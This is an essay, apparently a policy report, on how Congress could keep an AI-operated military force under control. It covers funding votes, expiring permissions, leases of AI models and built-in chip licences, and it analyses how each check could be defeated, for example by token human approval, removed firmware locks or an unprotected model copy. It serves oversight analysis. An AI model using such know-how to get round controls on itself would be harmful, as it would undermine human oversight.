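The strongest evidence that the funding vote can check an AI-operated force comes from the period before a government owns the machines. The Pentagon's earlier drone programme, Replicator, was struggling by 2025. Defense One (2026) attributes this to congressional criticism of its slow progress and to the lack of consistent funding and a permanent home.

The much larger plan for 2027 has met a similar obstacle. After the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option. The likely chair of the House Armed Services Committee was discussing a $1 trillion cap on defence spending. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported on 23 November that Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence funding subcommittee,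 had said Congress was "out of time" to pass such a bill.

The need for money has therefore delayed a large AI force when delay is most useful. The vote can slow a dangerous purchase even if members object only to its cost or the procedure. The delay also gives anyone who sees a threat to liberty time to persuade the others.

This advantage shrinks once the government has committed the money. Congress is funding the Pentagon through a stopgap law this autumn, yet the deputy director of Golden Dome, a planned national missile defence system, said in November that the programme was not slowing down. It was using reconciliation money it had already committed, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Officials have a reason to say their own programmes are on schedule, but committed money would keep a programme moving under a stopgap law.

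Congress could keep some influence over an AI force after the first purchase, because the force would still depend on industry for supplies. The Senate Appropriations Committee says that military operations in 2026 exposed "insufficient depth" in American munitions stocks and lasting limits on the industry that refills them. With stocks this thin, an AI force could not fight a major war for long without new orders, which Congress would have to fund. This is a serious objection to the idea that machines free a president from Congress, but it applies much less to a force that patrols a city and rarely fires. The committee also wants to spend more on munitions, which would give a future president larger stocks to draw on.

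Others would argue that Congress should not try to restrain an AI force in this way while rivals are building their own. Story asked how a country could safely forbid preparation for war unless it could also forbid the preparations of "every hostile nation". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will want to replace human operators with faster and perhaps cheaper AI systems, and that not doing so may look irresponsible. Forethought, which wants strong safeguards, also accepts that protecting a democracy is of little use if the democracy does not survive foreign competition.

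Story was arguing against a ban on peacetime armies, and the two-year clause does not impose one. Congress can keep funding an AI force as long as a rival threatens the country. But under such a threat, members may feel unable to refuse the money, however much they distrust the president who commands the force. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that rival countries might each insist that the other keep people in control of its forces, since even an enemy's officers may be safer than fully autonomous weapons. Such an agreement could make refusal less frightening, but each side would need a way to check the other's software, which is much easier to hide than a missile.

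## What could be made to expire instead of money?

Cutting off money stops an army slowly, and it might barely slow an AI force with charged batteries and full warehouses. Congress could instead set an expiry date on something else the force relies on, such as the law that makes soldiers obey, the authorization for a war, the permission to use the machines, the contract for their software, or a digital key inside them. The two-year limit has the advantage of being in the Constitution, whereas Congress would have to create the other limits, and a later Congress could undo them.

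### The law that makes soldiers obey

In early 1689 a regiment at Ipswich mutinied when King William III ordered it to Holland. English officers had no clear legal power to court-martial soldiers at home, so Parliament passed the first Mutiny Act. The act let courts martial punish mutiny and desertion, with death if necessary, but it expired after about seven months. Parliament then kept renewing the power, usually for a year at a time.

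In February 1788, an anonymous opponent of the American Constitution described what would happen if Britain's Mutiny Act expired. He wrote in The Founders' Constitution's *A [Maryland] Farmer, no. 2* that every soldier would become "the equal by law of the first general officer of the land". A private could ignore a colonel, and no military court could punish him. Parliament had two annual controls, because it voted on both the Act and the army's money every year. The Farmer complained that Americans would get only the control over money, and a weaker version of it, since Congress could fund the army for two years. He had heard that Congress already treated its articles of war, the American equivalent of the Mutiny Act, as permanent. Their modern successor, the Uniform Code of Military Justice, has no expiry date either.

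England had no Mutiny Act in force between 1698 and 1702. Parliament had cut the army in England to about 7,000 men by then, but the army did not dissolve, presumably because Parliament kept paying it.

Britain's military law still expires unless Parliament renews it. The Armed Forces Act 2006 governs discipline in all three services, and Parliament has to pass a new act every five years to keep it in force. Between acts, ministers can extend it by up to twelve months at a time with an order that both Houses must approve. The Armed Forces Act 2021 allowed these extensions only until the end of 2026, so in January 2026 the government introduced a bill to continue the system for another five years. If the law expired, members of the forces would still owe allegiance to the king, but their commanders could not punish them for disobeying an order.

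A British government normally controls the House of Commons, so it would lose this vote only if many of its own supporters rebelled. An American version would be easier to block, because either chamber could refuse. But refusing during a war would be reckless, since soldiers could then desert under attack without punishment. A threat to refuse would therefore be hard to believe in wartime, when the army is at its largest.

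Letting a law like the Mutiny Act expire would do little to check an AI force, because drones do not obey out of fear of a court martial. It would still allow the pilots, technicians and officers to leave without being court-martialled. That would matter for a force with as many pilots as Ukraine's, but much less for one that a few dozen people could run.

### Permission to fight a war

Congress can also limit how long a president may fight. In October 1983 it authorized US Marines to stay in Lebanon for eighteen months. President Reagan withdrew them early the next year, after a bombing killed 241 American service members, so the deadline never took effect.

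Other authorizations have had no end date. In 2002 Congress authorized the invasion of Iraq, and it did not repeal the authorization until December 2025. In January 2020 the first Trump administration cited it to help justify a drone strike in Baghdad that killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general. Few of the members who voted in 2002 to remove Saddam Hussein are likely to have expected the authorization to be used against an Iranian official.

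In *Limited War and the Constitution* (2011), Yale law professors Bruce Ackerman and Oona Hathaway proposed that the House and Senate adopt rules under which any authorization of a limited war would expire after two years unless Congress chose another date. After the deadline, the rules would bar new money for the war, except what the military needed to wind it down.

The proposal would apply the two-year clause's limit to each war separately. This would correct a weakness in the clause, because Congress could end a war without threatening the pay of every soldier at home. Like the point of order that Levy and McNellis proposed for long-term funding, the rules would need no presidential signature, but each chamber could waive them.

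Ackerman and Hathaway rely on money to enforce the deadline, so cheap machines would weaken their rules just as they would weaken any other funding ban. The two wrote about Iraq, where the United States had to keep paying, feeding and supplying well over 100,000 troops.

A president might also never ask for an authorization. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) describes Donald Trump as having gone to war with Iran in 2026 in defiance of Congress. The War Powers Resolution is supposed to prevent this kind of war from continuing by requiring a president to stop unauthorized hostilities after 60 days, or 90 if the troops need time to withdraw. But in 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past the deadline, arguing that the operation did not count as "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little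 risk of casualties. That argument would apply even more strongly to a war fought only by machines.

Expiring war authorizations also leave out the danger that most worried the founders, the use of an army at home. They cover foreign wars, so their expiry would not stop a president from sending robots to patrol an American city.

### Permission to use the machines

Congress could forbid the armed forces to use a class of autonomous weapon domestically after, say, 30 September 2029, unless it had passed a new permission by then. This would restrict authority instead of money, so it would apply to machines the army had already bought.

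The original statute would have to get past the president's veto. After that, either chamber could end the permission by declining to renew it, just as the two-year clause lets either chamber end army funding. But a friendly Congress could repeal the statute at the president's request.

The Constitution probably allows such a law. It gives Congress a separate power to make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces", which courts have mostly applied to military justice. In *The Land and Naval Forces Clause* (2018), Rudesill argues that these words also give Congress power over military operations that affect outsiders, and that the 1878 ban on using soldiers as police rests partly on this second power. The words also cover the navy, so an expiring permission could apply to armed drone boats, which the two-year clause does not cover. But the Supreme Court has not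 endorsed this second power, and Rudesill cites the law professor John Yoo, who denies that Congress can limit a president's use of the military by statute.

The annual defence authorization bill would be the natural place for such a rule. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would write much of the Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons into law. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

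The House draft would require less. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping each use of force. Neither draft appears to require Congress to renew its permission for the weapons.

*The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), suggests that if Congress writes detailed rules into the bill, it could make them expire after one or two years, because rigid rules may become obsolete. That concern is reasonable, but an expiry date on a restriction has the opposite effect from one on a permission. If Congress failed to act, the rules would lapse and the Pentagon could do more than before. A president who disliked the rules could veto their renewal. Congress has already put an expiry date on one control, the Pentagon's duty to report every year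 on its lethal autonomous weapons, which ends on 31 December 2029.

Passing the bill has been unusually difficult this year. The House approved its version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier. Democrats in both chambers objected mainly to the war in Iran. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The bill remained unfinished on 12 November, when Democrats were trying to remove a provision on weapons technology and Israel (Ioanes 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

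A law that required renewal would need a good definition of the weapons it covered. The Pentagon's directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A weapon doesn't count as autonomous if a person approves each target, so after the permission expired, an administration could keep the machines running by assigning a few people to click "approve". *Small Wars Journal* cites a *New Yorker* report that a person using the Maven targeting system needed only four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it.

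A threshold based on users would fail for a similar reason. The 2026 defence law requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems, meaning those with at least 500 users in the department. A system that only twenty officers used to direct 100,000 drones would not qualify.

The military would also want an exception for emergencies, and a president who had lost a renewal vote would have a strong reason to use it. The current directive lets the deputy secretary of defense waive its reviews for an "urgent military need". The 2026 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days and estimate how long it will last. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to require another notice when a waiver outlasts that estimate, because it could otherwise continue for years without attention.

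The exception would be hard to leave out, because people could be killed if permission expired in the middle of a war. Warships already carry guns and missiles that can fire automatically at attacks too fast for a person to handle. Congress could exempt such defences and allow perhaps 90 days to withdraw other weapons from combat. It could be much stricter about armed machines inside the United States, where a sudden stop would usually do less harm.

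### Renting the force

Congress could also try to make an AI force depend on yearly payments. It could ban the army from buying permanent copies of AI models and fund only one-year contracts for models, computing and maintenance. Much of this spending would fall under the two-year limit as GAO reads it. If Congress refused to renew the funding, the suppliers could end the service.

A president could probably find the money for an AI company's contract without Congress, because the sums are small. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's ran for two years, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year, less than the private donation towards military pay that the government accepted that autumn.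 Congress would have more leverage over computing, because the Pentagon's 2027 request for it was hundreds of times larger.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows another problem with leasing. Anthropic's terms for military users of Claude prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

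Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. It accepted that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) later supported the government's side in court. One of its fellows argued that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because people accountable to the public should set the terms of war.

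On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military supply chain or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered that the company be designated a supply-chain risk, with up to six months for the transition.

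The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The judge also noted that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorized work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

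The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude for now. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. It warned that companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it.

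Whichever side wins, Congress had no part in the dispute. A company and the president's own department were deciding whether the military could use a model for autonomous warfare, and by April Congress had passed no law on the subject. Someone who agrees with Anthropic's two limits could still object to a private company setting them, because a different supplier might sell the Pentagon anything the Pentagon wanted, or use its position to pursue its own aims.

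Anthropic also had less control than the word "lease" suggests. The California court found that Anthropic's limits on how Claude could be used existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them technically, could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, and had no secret way into a model once the military had installed it. If the Pentagon had kept running its copy after the contract ended, Anthropic could have gone to court and withheld updates, but it could not have switched the model off.

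A supplier has that power only if the service runs on its own equipment, as Starlink does. A company with such control could disable part of an army during a war. If Congress wanted to use leases, it would have to make the contracts end automatically when the funding ended, and forbid suppliers to continue the service on credit or for free. It would also have to prevent the president from forcing suppliers to continue, which Hegseth threatened to do.

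### A licence inside the machine

A machine could be built to stop working after a set date. Most published proposals for this concern the expensive chips that run large AI models. They were designed to enforce export controls or prevent dangerous training, not to help a legislature check its army.

James Petrie described a simple version, called offline licensing, in a 2024 paper on AI chip export controls. The chip works only if it has an unused licence from a regulator. The regulator signs each licence with a secret digital key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key cannot produce signatures, so the chip's owner cannot use it to make valid licences.

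The owner of a chip without an internet connection may be able to set its clock back and keep using an expired licence. The licence can avoid this problem by allowing a fixed amount of use, which the chip counts in protected memory. With a licence for 2,000 hours, a drone that flies eight hours a day will stop after 250 days, but one in a warehouse will keep its whole allowance for years. A limit on use would therefore work badly against a president who was saving the machines for later. A limit by date would work better, but the drone would need a clock that its owner could not change.

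Parts of this technology already exist. Petrie thought some existing chips could support a basic version within a year through a change to their firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. But in August 2025 Nvidia publicly rejected putting kill switches in its chips, arguing that they would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. No army is publicly known to have put its weapons under a licence that its legislature controls.

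The nearest military precedent is the permissive action link, a coded lock that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The weapon will not work without a code from higher authority. The executive branch controls the codes, so the locks protect against a rogue officer or a thief but do not restrain a president. Britain does not use such codes on its missile submarines, whose crews might have to act after an attack had destroyed the government.

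If the Pentagon kept the key that signs the licences, it could renew its own permission. Congress could instead split the key between the House and the Senate, so that a licence needed both halves and either chamber could refuse, as it can with army money. But an enemy who destroyed or stole one half could block every renewal, and a spare copy would give thieves another target.

Renewals could also fail on the battlefield. An enemy might jam the signal that delivers them, or a unit might be out of contact for weeks. A longer licence reduces this risk but gives a president who has lost the vote more time to use the machines. A drone should check its licence before take-off, so that it doesn't crash if the licence runs out mid-flight.

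Staggering the renewals would limit the effect of an accidental lapse. Suppose every machine has a one-year licence and the renewal dates fall evenly through the year. If Congress stopped issuing licences, about a twelfth of the fleet would stop each month. A delay as long as the 43-day shutdown of 2025 would disable about 12 per cent of the machines, whereas a single renewal date could disable all of them. But a president who defied Congress would still have half the fleet after six months.

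The most serious problem is that the army would own the hardware. Petrie acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version, but thought they might be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That gives some protection against a smuggler, but much less against the US government, which has its own laboratories and could order the manufacturer to supply firmware without the check. The army could also replace a locked processor with an ordinary one, and anybody with an unprotected copy of an AI model could delete its expiry date.

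A lock would still be useful if removing it took time and many people. Thousands of machines would need work, and some of the engineers might refuse to do it or tell Congress. A president could avoid most of these obstacles by having the locks removed before the dispute began, so Congress would need its own inspectors to check the machines regularly.

### When renewal becomes routine

The table compares the five options as they would apply to an American AI force.

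| What expires | Effect on expiry | Who could defeat it | Cost in wartime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of military discipline | People can disobey without military punishment; machines keep working | Loyal staff, or a commander who needs few people | Commanders cannot punish desertion |
| War authorization | The president loses legal backing for one war | A president who claims to need no authorization | The enemy can wait for the deadline |
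| Permission to use the machines | Using them becomes illegal, even if the army owns them | A president who claims an emergency or adds token human approval | The military must withdraw weapons it relies on |
| Lease of models, computing and maintenance | The supplier may end the service | A president who buys a copy, pays from elsewhere or compels the supplier | A company could disable part of the force |
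| Technical licence | Machines stop when their licences run out | Whoever controls the signing key, firmware or hardware | Jamming or a lost key could disable working machines |

Any of these renewals could become a formality. Joseph Story noticed in 1833 that the vote on army money no longer attracted attention. Britain's yearly order to extend its military law usually passes after a short debate. Legislators who have renewed something twenty times may stop asking what it permits, and a president can then cite those votes as evidence of approval.

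But a routine renewal can still fail. In March 2020 three surveillance powers that Congress had extended several times, two of them from the Patriot Act of 2001, expired because the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on a bill. Even then, the law let investigators keep using the powers in cases that had begun earlier.

The defence authorization bill is another example of a bill that Congress passes routinely but can still refuse. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and Basumallik and colleagues call it one of the few bills that members feel they must pass. In 2026 it passed the House by four votes and stalled in the Senate, because many members opposed a war.

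Members of Congress are more likely to refuse permission for a weapon when refusing doesn't also block weapons they support. If Congress put permission for every autonomous weapon into one large defence bill, a member who distrusted robots in American cities could reject them only by voting against missile defences too. A separate vote on armed machines inside the United States would let that member reject them without also withdrawing permission for weapons on ships at sea.
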